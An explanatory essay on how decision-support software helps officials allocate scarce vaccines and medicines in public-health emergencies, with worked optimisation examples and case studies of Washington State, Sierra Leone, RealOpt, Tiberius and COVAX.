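# Algorithmic suggestions and overloaded officials: human-in-the-loop decision support in public-health emergencies

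## What are these systems, and who is supposed to decide what?

Governments increasingly use software to help divide scarce vaccines, medicines, tests and staff among places during an epidemic. A public-health emergency is an event, such as an epidemic, in which health needs exceed what normal supplies, staff and procedures can handle. Allocation is the division of a limited stock among places or groups. A decision-support system is software that informs or proposes a decision that a person is supposed to make. A suggestion is a specific action the system proposes, such as sending 400 doses to a named district. The official is the public administrator who may accept, change or reject the suggestion. An override is an official's change to or rejection of a suggestion, and compliance is how closely the final decision matches the suggestion.

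A poor allocation can cause a stockout, in which a facility or a whole district runs out of a product, perhaps while a neighbour has plenty. The resulting harm is unmet demand, the quantity people needed but did not receive because stock was short.

### One week's vaccine

In the first week of February 2021, more than 600 facilities in Washington State asked for over 358,000 first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The state had 107,125 to give them. The Washington State Department of Health (2021) published these figures that Thursday, with an account of how its staff divided the doses. Staff started each Saturday and had to finish by Thursday night because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that handled the orders, set a Friday morning deadline.

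The work began with data. Hospitals, clinics and pharmacies entered their requests in the state's immunisation database, and the department asked local health departments where they thought vaccine should go. Staff then weighed each county's share of the eligible population, the stock each provider still held, how quickly it had used earlier deliveries, equity, and whether every type of site would get some. Mass vaccination sites received 36% of that week's vaccine, hospitals 23% and pharmacies 19%. Another 19% went to community health centres, local health departments and private practices, and 3% to tribes and urban Indian health programmes. The department named its factors but gave no weights for them, so the trade-offs fell to the staff. (The gap of some 250,000 doses between requests and supply is only a rough guide to unmet demand, since a clinic that expects a cut has a reason to ask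 for more than it needs.)

After approval, the order went to VTrckS, the CDC's vaccine ordering system. Under the CDC's *COVID-19 Vaccination Program Interim Playbook for Jurisdiction Operations* (2020), vaccine was to leave for the provider within 48 hours. Mistakes became much harder to correct after Thursday night, because the federal government would not move vaccine it had already shipped or pay anyone else to move it. The CDC also told states to allow transfers very sparingly, because vaccine that warms up in transit spoils.

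Other states kept a similar calendar. According to the State of Missouri's *Federal Ordering Process & Timeline*, officials reviewed stock on Monday, received the federal projection for the next week on Tuesday, compiled requests on Wednesday and settled the quantities on Thursday. They therefore had about two days to divide the supply after learning its size. Providers in North Carolina had even less time. According to NCDHHS's *Letter from NC Health and Human Services explains vaccination roll-out*, the department told them their share on Thursday evening, and they had until noon on Friday to accept or decline all or part of it.

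### Who could decide what

National allocators decided how much each state would get. GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, counts 64 receiving jurisdictions: the 50 states, the territories and six local programmes, such as New York City's. In a supplement to its playbook, the CDC (2020) planned to divide the available doses in proportion to population and to post each jurisdiction's figure in VTrckS every week as a cap on its orders. A state that ordered less than its cap kept the remainder for later, and the CDC would not pass it to anyone else. Under such a rule the national allocator's real choice is the rule itself, since the weekly numbers follow by arithmetic. (Federal staff worked in a data platform called Tiberius; COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, faced the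 same choice of rule among countries.)

State immunisation managers had much more discretion. They could approve or cut any provider's order within the cap, and the CDC asked them to consider whom the provider served, whether it could store the product and what it already had. Package sizes limited their choices, because the smallest order was 100 doses for most vaccine and 975 for the kind that needed ultra-cold storage. If all of Washington's first doses that week had come in lots of 975, the state would have had 109 full lots for more than 600 facilities.

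District pharmacists and local health officers know the individual sites, but how much they can decide varies from place to place and can change within months. *COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation* (2021), an April planning paper from the Washington State Department of Health, described local health departments as having served largely as advisers, with no more than a quarter of the doses passing through them. By then the state was giving them the choice of sites and quantities within their own counties. Emergency coordinators, who run the wider response, usually affect allocation indirectly, by opening a mass vaccination site or moving vaccinators to a town, which changes how many doses that town can use.

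In what logisticians call a pull system, the HEART Helpdesk explains, each facility works out what it needs and orders it. In a push system, the supplier sets the quantities and the facilities report their stock and consumption. The American vaccine programme combined the two. The federal government allocated doses to the states, clinics ordered what they needed, and state managers handled both. State and local health officials and other stakeholders told the GAO that states frequently did not know how many doses were coming or when. The CDC did not start giving states projections three weeks ahead until mid-February 2021.

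### Four stages of the work

Saying that software "helped" with such a week doesn't specify which part of the work it did. The usual way to be more exact comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides any task of this kind into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

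Under this scheme, the level of automation in the Washington week varied by stage. Acquisition was partly automatic. The database gathered the requests, but providers had to enter the figures and staff had to ask local health departments for their priorities. The state was weak at analysis, which means turning those entries into something usable, such as the doses each county has received per eligible resident. The state acknowledged in its planning paper that its information systems were fragmented, did not separate federal from state vaccinations well, and did not clearly identify where people had received their doses. At the selection stage, a population formula fixed the state's total, and people divided that total among the facilities. Carrying out the decision was the most automated stage. VTrckS took the orders and automatically added needles, syringes and record cards to match the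 number of doses.

The same authors graded the selection stage on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries that option out if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead, and at level 10 the computer acts without involving the person at all. The step from 5 to 6 is the important one for public allocation, because an official's silence then lets the suggestion go ahead instead of blocking it.

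### Informing, suggesting and acting

For most purposes, a coarser division into software that informs, suggests or acts is enough. Systems that inform are the most familiar. In *Optimization in the Context of COVID-19 Prediction and Control*, Jordan, Shin and colleagues (2021) distinguish dashboards, which only display the current state of the pandemic, from models, which use the data to generate something new, such as a forecast of hospital demand. Both can inform without suggesting what to do. For example, a model can forecast that cases will double in a county without recommending how many doses to send there.

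Boos (2024), in *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts*, distinguishes software that prepares a decision, leaving a person to work out what to do with its output, from software that suggests one, where the output already implies a particular action and only needs approval. With a human in the loop, no suggestion takes effect until a person approves it. Under review by exception, suggestions take effect unless they are flagged for a person to review or a person stops them. Boos calls this "offloading", and others call it a human on the loop. If nobody can intervene in time, the software has replaced the official for that decision.

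The practical difference is easiest to see by asking what happens if the official is too busy to respond before Friday's deadline.

| Arrangement | What the software produces | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Stock levels, maps, forecasts | There is no order, and someone still has to work out the quantities |
| Suggests, with a human in the loop | A complete list of quantities | No doses move |
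| Acts, with review by exception | A complete list that will become the orders | The doses ship, apart from any the system has held back for review |
| Acts without review | The orders themselves | The doses ship, and the official could not have stopped them |

A single programme can contain several of these arrangements. The supply kits in the CDC's playbook came automatically with every vaccine order. Providers could opt out of the kits that accompanied centrally distributed vaccine, which amounts to review by exception. Kits for vaccine shipped directly by the manufacturer were mandatory because they contained the diluent needed to prepare the doses. Few people would want an official to approve each box of syringes, since the quantity follows from the vaccine order and a surplus does little harm.

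Sierra Leone's medicine-allocation system belongs in the "suggests" row. It was used for routine supply rather than in an emergency, but the division of authority is unusually clear. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) reports that in May 2023 the developers and the national supply agency used the system in 5 of the country's 16 districts to propose how much each health facility should receive for the next quarter. Agency managers and district pharmaceutical managers reviewed the proposals in a familiar format before the allocations were final, and could override them.

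Boos warns that for every row of the table, what counts is how people use a system, whatever its designers intended. If the official ignores every suggestion and goes by instinct, the software does not even inform the decision. A system whose suggestions are all accepted without question hardly differs from full automation, even though a person signs each order. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough to catch its errors, can move a system down the table while its written procedure stays the same.

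### The usual reason for dividing the work

The usual reason for keeping both the software and the official is that each seems better at a different part of the job. Software can handle many quantities at once, while officials know local facts and answer to the public for choices about values.

The first half of this is plausible on arithmetic alone. Spending five minutes on each of 600 requests would take 50 hours, and the requests are not independent, since every dose added to one clinic has to come from another. Each new vaccine would add to the load, because Washington's planning paper recommended running the whole allocation cycle separately for each one. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers, most of them on healthcare, and found that optimisation often shortened waiting times and raised success rates,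 by as much as 50%. The review covered methods for allocating resources to individuals and excluded those for dividing stock among institutions, so the figure is encouraging for vaccine allocation but does not measure gains there.

The Washington department credited local health departments with "a deep knowledge of their communities" and proposed to keep data systems and monitoring for itself. A pharmacist may know that a clinic's freezer failed yesterday, or that half its vaccinators are ill, well before it appears in any database.

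Decisions about values are harder to assign. Esnaashari and colleagues give the example of hospital beds in a pandemic. A user can ask the software for the shortest waiting time possible with the existing beds, or for the fewest beds that keep waiting below some limit. Both calculations are sound, but they serve different aims. Washington had the same difficulty with its principles, which included maximizing benefit and reducing health inequities. Its April plan allowed larger allocations for places that used doses quickly, but also asked for appropriate supply to socially vulnerable areas. Where vulnerable areas are short of vaccinators, those two instructions conflict, and someone has to decide how far to follow each.

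The official who approves the list on Thursday night is probably not the one who decides. Whoever set the software's goal made most of the choice weeks earlier, and the list shows quantities but not what a different goal would have produced. We also can't assume the designers thought it through, because ethics was considered when choosing what to optimise in only about a third of the papers in the review.

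The standard rationale depends on what people do, and it could fail in several ways. The data may be too poor for the software's arithmetic to help. Officials may have the local knowledge but no time to apply it, or they may apply it and make the allocation worse. High compliance with the software's suggestions does not rule out these failures. In Sierra Leone, the final allocations overlapped with the suggested ones by 0.89 to 1, where 1 is a complete match, and the government later extended the system to every public health facility in the country. That overlap is equally consistent with managers checking each quantity and agreeing with nearly all of them, or signing whatever arrived. Determining which happened would require a record of what the managers examined and changed, and of whether the facilities were better supplied as a result.

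## How does software turn stock and need into a suggested allocation?

Suppose a national supply agency has 1,000 courses of a medicine to divide among three districts in an outbreak. Its analysts think each district is equally likely to need a low or a high number of courses.

| District | Population | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 200 | 400 |
| B | 30,000 | 300 | 500 |
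| C | 20,000 | 400 | 600 |

In this invented example, the smallest district has the greatest need, as can happen when an outbreak starts there. Total demand averages 1,200 courses, so the agency should expect some people to go without however it divides the stock.

### Fixed shares

The simplest method is a fixed proportional rule. The agency multiplies the stock by each district's share of the population, which gives A 500 courses, B 300 and C 200. The CDC planned to divide vaccine among the states this way. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* describes a more elaborate version that Sierra Leone's medical supplies agency used for routine supplies before its present system. The agency typically reserved 70% of its stock for district medical stores and 15% for each of two groups of hospitals. It then gave every district a percentage of the 70%, taking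 into account population, poverty, the type of product and what facilities had requested. A district given a tenth of that portion received 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%, of the national stock.

A rule of this kind is useful in an emergency because anyone can check the arithmetic, it needs no forecast, and, where population alone sets the shares, a district gains nothing by exaggerating its requests. But the shares stay the same as the outbreak changes. In the example, A receives 500 courses and can use at most 400. B has enough if its demand is low and falls 200 short if it is high, so its average shortage is 100. C falls short by 200 or 400, an average of 300. Expected unmet demand is therefore 400 courses, while at least 100 go unused in A.

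### A forecast, then an optimiser

The alternative is to forecast each district's demand and then search for the allocation that leaves the least demand unmet. The forecast has to be a range of possible demands with their probabilities, like the table above. Sierra Leone's system uses this kind of optimisation. Its forecasts come from a model trained on consumption records from all facilities, so a rainy-season rise in demand for malaria medicine at clinics with good records can inform the forecast for clinics with poor ones.

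Write $a_i$ for the quantity sent to district $i$, $D_i$ for its uncertain demand beyond what it already holds, and $S$ for the total stock. The optimiser solves

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_n \ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\max(D_i - a_i,\ 0)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \le S.$$

The "max" term counts shortages and ignores surpluses, so spare courses in one district cannot cancel out a shortage in another. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible demands. In practice, the software draws many possible sets of demands from the forecast and finds the allocation with the lowest average shortage across them. It can do this quickly with linear programming, a standard method for minimising a total subject to limits.

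An extra course sent to a district prevents one unit of unmet demand if somebody there would have gone without it, and none if not. Its expected benefit is therefore the probability that the district's demand exceeds the number of courses already allocated to it, $P(D_i > a_i)$. The next course should go wherever that probability is highest.

In the example, A is certain to use its first 200 courses, B its first 300 and C its first 400, for a total of 900. Each further course has a 50% chance of being used in any district that has not reached its high figure. The last 100 courses therefore reduce expected unmet demand by 50, from 300 to 250, whichever district gets them. On average, the same stock meets 150 more units of need than it did under the population rule.

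The formula gives the same score to each possible placement of those last 100 courses. The software will still print a single answer, say 300/300/400, without showing that 200/300/500 scored the same. An official could move the courses for any good reason, such as evenness, without worsening the model's own measure. If A, B and C receive about 267, 333 and 400, expected unmet demand is still 250, and every district is sure of at least about two-thirds of what it needs, whereas with 200/300/500, A might get only half.

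If demand in each district is independent of the others, a better forecast could reduce unmet demand in this example by at most 37.5 courses on average. Even an agency that saw the real demand before shipping would leave an average of 212.5 courses unmet, and only more stock would reduce that shortfall.

A common shortcut is to plan on average demand alone, which here is 300, 400 and 500 courses. On those figures, no allocation does better than 300/400/300, which leaves demand for 200 courses unmet. When the uncertainty is included, expected unmet demand under that allocation is 300 courses, because C has a shortage even when its demand is low. *Resource Distribution Under Spatiotemporal Uncertainty of Disease Spread* (2021) tested the same shortcut on a model of US vaccine distribution to ten federal health regions, using 1,000 simulated demand scenarios. In the first phase, the single-forecast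 plan left the most demand unmet, and a "robust" method, which also guards against errors in the forecast's probabilities, did best. An ordinary probabilistic plan fell in between, but its national total hid a local shortage of about 4% of demand in the region around Denver, where demand was relatively low.

### Unmet demand or stockouts?

So far the formula has minimised unmet demand. A ministry might instead want to minimise stockouts, which sounds similar and is easier to measure, because facilities report when they run out but nobody records the patients who leave without supplies.

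| Allocation (A/B/C) | Expected unmet demand | Expected number of districts running out |
|---|---|---|
| 500/300/200 (by population) | 400 | 1.5 |
| 300/300/400 (least unmet demand) | 250 | 1.5 |
| 400/500/100 (fewest stockouts) | 400 | 1 |
| 400/0/600 (also fewest stockouts) | 400 | 1 |

Sending 400/500/100 fully protects A and B and cuts expected stockouts from 1.5 to 1, but leaves C certain to run short by at least 300 courses. Unmet demand returns to 400, the same as under the population rule. The allocation in the last row does equally well on stockouts even though B gets nothing. Once a district is going to run out anyway, sending it supplies doesn't change the number of stockouts. The developers of the Sierra Leone system rejected this measure because an optimiser could deprive a few high-volume facilities of stock to keep all the others well supplied.

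Minimising unmet demand is a value choice too. It treats every course as equally important, whether it would go to a nurse, a child or someone likely to recover without it. It also treats leftovers as harmless, which is wrong for a vaccine that will spoil. Planners can change both assumptions by assigning penalties to shortages and leftovers. *Optimization Modeling for Pandemic Vaccine Supply Chain Management* (2023), a review, describes vaccine models built on the "newsvendor" problem, named after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many will sell. The solution depends on the penalty for being one unit short divided by the sum of that penalty and the penalty for having one left over. Planners have to decide how large each penalty should be. If they judge a missing dose to be nine times as bad as a wasted one, the ratio is 0.9, and with enough supply a district should hold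 the quantity that will cover its demand nine times out of ten.

The choice matters most when supplies are very short, because minimising total unmet demand then gives almost no guidance. If the agency had 300 courses instead of 1,000, any division that kept within the three low-demand figures would leave an expected 900 unmet, even one that sent everything to B. Washington's week, with requests for more than three times the supply, was close to this. If the requests were genuine, almost any split would have used every dose. In Sierra Leone, total stock was often roughly equal to total need, and shortages came largely from having stock in the wrong places, which an optimiser can do a lot to correct. In the worst weeks of an emergency, officials who want the software's help must first decide who has priority and enter that decision into it.

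### Sites, staff and routes

Once stock reaches a district, officials still have to distribute it to people. After an anthrax attack, for example, US planners aim to get antibiotics to everyone exposed within 48 hours, which means opening, staffing and supplying temporary dispensing sites. RealOpt, a suite of programs that operations researchers developed with the CDC, helps with much of this work. *Advancing Public Health and Medical Preparedness with Operations Research* (2013) reports that RealOpt had over 6,500 US users among public-health and emergency directors, and had been used in hundreds of drills and real events, including vaccination against seasonal and H1N1 influenza.

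In *Optimization and Decision Strategies for Medical Preparedness and Emergency Response*, a doctoral thesis from the team behind RealOpt, Chen (2013) explains how the software chooses sites. A planner outlines the region on a map, marks candidate buildings, and enters how many households each can serve and the maximum distance people may travel. The software divides the region into squares, which were a mile on each side in Chen's tests. It first finds the smallest number of sites that can serve every square within the travel and capacity limits. It then keeps to that number and assigns squares to sites so that households travel the least in total. The software therefore puts having fewer sites ahead of shortening journeys, and opens an extra site only when it is needed to satisfy a limit.

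The search is hard because there are so many possible combinations. On 2,904 test cases from metropolitan Atlanta, which has 5.2 million people, a specialised exact solver needed up to 300,000 seconds of computing time, about three and a half days, and still failed to solve one case. Chen's alternative was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate plans, combines parts of the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. It came within 8% of the best answer in 15 minutes or less. If the best plan needed 50 sites, a plan 8% worse would open 54, which a planner with two days to protect a city might reasonably accept.

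Staffing needs a different technique, because no simple formula gives the length of a queue when people arrive irregularly and each station takes a variable time. RealOpt therefore combines optimisation with simulation:

1. It assigns the available workers to registration, screening, dispensing and other stations, using rough estimates of where queues will form.
2. It simulates a shift, with people arriving, waiting and moving from station to station.
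3. It shifts workers to remove breaches of the planner's limits on waiting times, queue lengths and workload, and runs the simulation again until it finds little further improvement.

Chen also added a model of infection inside the site, since a clinic that draws large crowds during an epidemic can spread the disease. Planners can then compare layouts that process people quickly with layouts where fewer people get infected, and choose how much speed to give up.

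The last step is planning delivery routes. RealOpt can plan how workers collect items inside a warehouse, but for trucks the US national stockpile offered states a separate free program, SNS TourSolver, according to the preparedness journal DomPrep. *The Multi-phase spatial meta-heuristic algorithm for public health emergency transportation* (Irany, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) describes how a comparable planning tool, RE-PLAN, builds routes. The tool picks the two dispensing sites farthest apart and grows a route from each by repeatedly adding the nearest remaining site. It then links each route to the nearest warehouse, splits any route that would take too long, and removes sites from any route whose combined orders would not fit on the truck. In the paper's example, deliveries take 12 of the 48 hours and leave 36 for dispensing. If a routing error stretched deliveries to 18 hours, every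 site would have to serve people 20% faster, which could require more staff.

The evidence that RealOpt improves on plans made without it comes mostly from drills. *Large-Scale Dispensing for Emergency Response to Bioterrorism and Infectious-Disease Outbreak* (Lee, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2006) describes an anthrax exercise in DeKalb County, Georgia, which used the software's staffing plan. DeKalb had the highest throughput of all the counties running the exercise at the same time, with no more labour than the others. That is encouraging, but the counties differed in more than their software. INFORMS's *2012 Edelman Finalist CDC*, a summary from the professional society for operations research, reports much larger gains from before-and-after studies of a sample of events, with throughput up by 175% to 1,000% and staffing needs down by 32% to 85%. I expect gains of that size mainly where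 the earlier arrangements were poor.

Descriptions of RealOpt also differ on its role in the decision. The developer's page, *RealOpt*, promises "detailed instructions with very little input from the user", which would make its output a suggestion awaiting approval. NACCHO, the association of local health departments, advertised to planners a CDC training course that presented the software as a way to validate throughput rates and staffing, a use in which it checks a plan that people have already made.

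### Planners against the optimiser

Most officials who divide supplies by hand don't solve the formula above, and research on disaster relief gives some idea of what they do instead. Gralla (2012), in *Human and Modeling Approaches for Humanitarian Transportation Planning*, watched ten teams of experienced logisticians in a training exercise set in a fictional country. The teams had to decide which relief cargo to load onto which trucks and helicopters, and where to send them. They spent much of their time working out what the plan should achieve, then made dispatch decisions one at a time, following rules such as "highest-priority destinations first". They rarely looked for ways to accept a worse result now in exchange for a better one later.

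To compare this approach with an optimiser, Gralla developed a way to score plans by surveying expert logisticians. The logisticians cared most about the total amount delivered and least about cost. They wanted to prioritise vulnerable communities and urgent items without excluding others. Gralla then programmed sixteen versions of the teams' rules and tested them against an optimiser on a simplified form of the exercise.

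The optimiser delivered the most cargo, but the best rule came close, at 95% of the optimiser's total. (Gralla puts the average at 75%, but the tonnages in the results work out at about 81%.) The 5% gap was 81 tonnes, equivalent to some 2,000 rolls of plastic sheeting for shelter. The real teams did much worse than the programmed versions of their own rules. They had to invent the rules, keep track of the information and apply the rules consistently under pressure. That suggests a good part of the benefit of software could come from consistency alone. Gralla and Goentzel (2018), in *Humanitarian transportation planning*, therefore recommend automating a simple rule that ranks destinations by priority or distance, because planners could easily understand and use it.

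The scoring formula was also flawed, because it added up the cargo reaching high-priority places without measuring how evenly it was distributed among them. Of the sixteen rules, the one with the best overall score served the nearest destinations first and delivered almost nothing to the areas around one of the towns.

People had blind spots too. The teams used helicopters to ferry cargo between two towns only for the first couple of days, until trucks could get through. The optimiser kept using this helicopter link after that to increase total capacity, which Gralla thinks the logisticians might have rejected as a waste of expensive flying time. When a suggestion looks odd, the model may lack information the official has, or it may have found an option the official overlooked, and the official can't tell which from the quantities alone.

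This comparison also favoured the optimiser because the exercise had complete information and did not change over its six days. Gralla leaves open whether optimised plans would still work well in a situation that changes.

### What the models leave out

Shefa, Milburn and Gralla (2026), in *Online path planning for disaster response*, interviewed logistics staff at US government, non-profit and private response organisations and compared their work with the assumptions in routing research. Many models need the probability that each road is open and immediate news when one closes, but the organisations were unlikely to have either. Some models also prioritise speed over reliability, which does not suit the people running the deliveries. *Field Driven Heuristics for Routing Decisions in Humanitarian Supply Chains* adds that regulations can change abruptly and that field teams lose contact with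 their coordination centres. Such problems help explain why, according to *Evidence-Based Vehicle Planning for Humanitarian Field Operations*, researchers keep proposing advanced planning tools but success stories about their use are lacking.

Staff shortages can make even a correctly calculated delivery useless. On a field visit in Sierra Leone, the developers of the medicine system found a small health post closed for two days in a row. More medicine would not have helped its patients that week, but a formula based only on stock and demand would keep sending it.

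Political priorities affect allocations through government instructions. Gralla reports that during the 2010 floods in Pakistan, the UN-led logistics team followed government directions about which relief kits to fly first. A modeller can turn such an order into a weight or a fixed minimum, but someone has to update the model each time the order changes.

Poor data is harder to notice, because the software produces equally exact quantities from good and bad records. Sierra Leone's old spreadsheet relied on requests collected by hand, and when time was short the government often used outdated ones. Consumption records have a subtler fault. A clinic that runs out after 50 courses records a consumption of 50, even if 200 people came. A forecast trained on that figure would send too little again. The developers of the new system discarded months with stockouts and, where records were poor, pulled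 the forecast towards an estimate based on population. That estimate is less biased but misses seasonal changes and sudden surges. (Greece's border-testing system, Eva, faced a related problem, since where it sent tests determined what officials could learn.)

The developers also removed the highest and lowest 5% of values as likely data-entry errors. This is sensible for routine supply, but in an epidemic some of the highest values may result from the outbreak. A district pharmacist who has seen the queue may be the only person who can distinguish those values from errors.

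## How was the work divided when COVID-19 vaccines were rationed?

A pharmacist who spots a wrong figure can help only if there is still time to change it and someone with the power to change it listens. During the vaccine shortage of 2020 and 2021, people spotted errors in the output of allocation software at three levels. The US government used Tiberius to divide doses among states, COVAX divided them among countries, and Stanford Medicine, a university health system in California, used a points formula to rank its own employees. Stanford differs from the other two cases because its formula ranked individuals and hospital managers made the decisions, but it is relevant because people reportedly saw that the list was wrong before it took effect.

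### Tiberius

Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to develop and deliver COVID-19 vaccines, used a platform called Tiberius, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, to work out how many doses each state could order. According to the Department of Defense's *Tiberius Platform Aids COVID-19 Logistics, Delivery*, Tiberius came into full use over the Labor Day weekend in early September 2020, about three months before the first vaccine shipped. It combined census figures with records from the CDC's ordering system and from delivery companies, and it could map priority groups such as nursing home residents by zip code.

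Each week, federal staff ran an algorithm that used a fixed rule to divide doses among jurisdictions in proportion to their adult populations. State staff then used Tiberius to choose the destinations, from doctors' offices to large medical centres. "The federal government is running the algorithm, but the states will make the decision," said Paul Mango, a senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Federal officials promised to follow the states' choices.

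Some states found that this arrangement added to their work. In a 2021 New York Times article that San Jose Inside republished, Michelle Fiscus, who ran Tennessee's immunisation programme, called it "so cumbersome". Pfizer and Moderna doses had separate weekly quotas, so a state had to draw up a delivery plan for each, even when both were going to the same clinics. Fiscus's team started with a big paper map covered in sticky notes. Washington built its own allocation system from federal and local data, and Alaska's staff reviewed community risks line by line in spreadsheets. In the plans they filed with the CDC in autumn 2020, some states had warned that week-by-week quotas would make it hard to plan a campaign lasting months.

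The census figures raised a different concern because they came from the American Community Survey, a household survey that may undercount unauthorised immigrants and tribal communities. Under a proportional rule, a state due 100,000 doses would get about 95,000 if the survey missed 5% of its adults and was right everywhere else. Demographers told the Times that no better source existed, but that the margins of error could be high for the smallest census areas. The risk was therefore greater in states that used the same data to divide doses locally. HHS replied that the survey was only a baseline and that officials were working to get vaccine to tribal communities. The article doesn't estimate how many doses any community lost because of an undercount.

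Officials in Oklahoma caught a different error. A federal formula had overestimated how many doses nursing homes would need, so the officials moved the surplus to people aged 65 or older who lived outside those homes.

### The December shortfall

Regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine on Friday 11 December 2020. The following week, state staff ordering their second deliveries in VTrckS found far fewer doses than they had planned on. Minnesota's second-week figure fell from 58,000 to 33,150, according to MPR News' *General sorry for 'miscommunication' over vaccine shipments to states* (2020). Angry governors in more than a dozen states complained of similar cuts, which had nothing to do with population data.

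In the Miami Herald's *States thought they would get more COVID vaccines*, published on 17 December, an unnamed federal official said that states had practised for months on Tiberius with projected deliveries. Nobody removed those projections when the vaccine was authorised, and state staff mistook them for real allocations. The official said that everything in the platform had been for planning, and that the states had not been clearly told so. In the same article, an HHS spokesperson called the reports of reductions incorrect and said that the numbers "locked in with states have not been changed or adjusted".

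Two days later General Gustave Perna, who ran the programme's logistics, apologised for what he called a "planning error", according to The Hill's *Top official apologizes for vaccine ‘miscommunication’*. Far fewer doses were ready for release than states had been told to expect in forecasts. White and Colvin (2020) explain in *General sorry for ‘miscommunication’ over vaccine shipments* that manufactured doses still have to pass quality and sterility tests, which can take up to a month. Perna told reporters, "I am the one who approved forecast sheets. I'm the one who approved allocations."

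The denial and the apology can be reconciled. HHS could truthfully say that it had not reduced a firm allocation, because the larger numbers had never been firm. Perna's account makes clear that states had planned on provisional figures, as does an Operation Warp Speed official's later statement to the GAO that actual allocations were lower than those first communicated. There is less evidence that old practice figures in Tiberius caused the confusion. That claim comes from one anonymous official, and Perna did not answer questions about the specifics.

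The formula seems to have worked. The GAO found that the second week's Pfizer allocation was more than 25% below the first week's in 51 of the 55 jurisdictions with data. Nationally, states received 2.9 million doses in the first week, and an HHS notice obtained by The Hill listed 2 million for the second, 31% less. A fixed population formula would produce a similar drop everywhere. If Minnesota's share stayed the same, its original figure of 58,000 implied a national supply of about 3.5 million. Tiberius had correctly divided a much smaller total than states expected, so an expert checking every share would have found no error.

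This also helps to explain a complaint in the Times article that Tiberius was a "black box", even though anyone could reproduce its formula on a calculator. Rebecca Weintraub, a Harvard physician who had studied the states' vaccine plans, asked why states were getting different numbers of doses than they expected. Knowing the formula would not have answered her question, because states also needed to know how officials had arrived at the total and how likely it was to change.

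The anonymous official told McClatchy, the news group behind the Miami Herald report, that the Tiberius numbers should be correct from then on. In January, federal announcements created new confusion. On 12 January the HHS secretary said that the government was releasing its entire supply instead of holding back second doses, which led some state officials to expect bigger deliveries. Three days later the secretary clarified that there was no such reserve. On 26 January the White House promised states three-week projections, which began to arrive in mid-February.

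The secretary also announced on 12 January that the formula would change within two weeks to reflect the number of residents 65 or older and the percentage of doses each state had used. This would have made a state's supply depend partly on how quickly its vaccinations were reported and reviewed, since providers had up to 72 hours to report a vaccination and states had another 24 hours to review the data. By 11 February officials were again saying that allocations would follow adult population.

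From February, new federal programmes also sent doses directly to pharmacies and health centres. According to GAO's *HHS Agencies’ Planned Reviews of Vaccine Distribution and Communication Efforts* (2021), state and local officials initially had little or no information about those shipments, which made it harder to decide where to send the doses they controlled. States still had full authority over where their own doses went, but they could no longer tell which places were short of vaccine.

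### COVAX's rules

COVAX had to divide doses among countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran it with CEPI, which funds vaccine development, and Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries. WHO's *An update on the allocation of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) lists 190 participating countries. Of these, 92 were eligible for financial support and the rest paid for their own doses.

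In a guide for governments, COVAX (2020) set out two phases. In the first, every country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people, or for a smaller share if it had requested one. WHO chose 20% because health workers and people at high risk made up about that share of the world's population. As far as practical, coverage would rise at the same pace everywhere. In the second phase, if supplies were still very short, countries at higher risk would get their doses sooner. Staff would score risk from measures such as how fast the virus was spreading and how full the hospitals were, then use their judgment to allow for local circumstances. COVAX expected the scores to change delivery dates by weeks rather than months.

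Converting these rules into quantities was complicated because there were several vaccines, and countries differed in which ones they could store and were willing to use. Linksbridge's *Optimizing COVAX* describes how the firm's data scientists built an algorithm to do this in eight weeks. The algorithm had to keep allocations within limits on supply, each country's infrastructure and the time between doses, while keeping coverage as even as possible and matching countries' preferences. By Linksbridge's count, 65% of recipients got their first choice of vaccine. According to Budish, Kettler and colleagues (2022), COVAX also considered but did not implement an exchange that would have matched vaccines to preferences more closely.

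For practical reasons, small countries did not always get doses in proportion to their populations. The country table in Gavi's *Allocation Round 3* (2021) lists 100,800 doses each for Barbados and Mauritius in the first large round, although Mauritius has more than four times as many people. The guide had warned of such exceptions, because a shipment for a tiny share of a small population may not be worth sending.

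### Two bodies and a signature

COVAX split the human work between two groups. A Joint Allocation Taskforce of WHO and Gavi staff ran the algorithm and wrote a proposal, which the Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group then reviewed. The group's 12 members served in their personal capacities, according to WHO's *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19 Vaccine Access* (2021). They could ask the taskforce for clarification, discuss adjustments with it and decide whether to validate the proposal. WHO's deputy director-general signed off last. Countries could also opt out of a vaccine or delay their doses.

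The group had little time for its work. Documents in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *COVAX* (2021) describe the first large round, which covered 237 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine for 142 participants. WHO cleared the vaccine for emergency use on Monday 15 February 2021. The taskforce dated its proposal that Friday, and the group met on the following Monday and Tuesday. All 12 members attended both meetings and reached a consensus with no recorded disagreement. For the next round, of 14.1 million Pfizer doses, the group had two meetings a week apart and again recorded no disagreement.

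Gavi's *COVAX Facility and COVAX AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study Annexes* covers the whole first phase, which ran until early 2022. COVAX used the mechanism to allocate 1.6 billion doses in 14 rounds and 13 "administrative adjustments". The adjustments accounted for 45% of the doses. In one, after the algorithm had run, staff added countries to the list, gave some countries more doses to fill their ultra-cold storage, and cut the doses of others that could not use them quickly enough. In the largest, a team working on the Pfizer vaccine calculated an allocation of 320 million doses, a fifth of the total, from the number of adults still unvaccinated, each country's storage and how fast it had used earlier deliveries.

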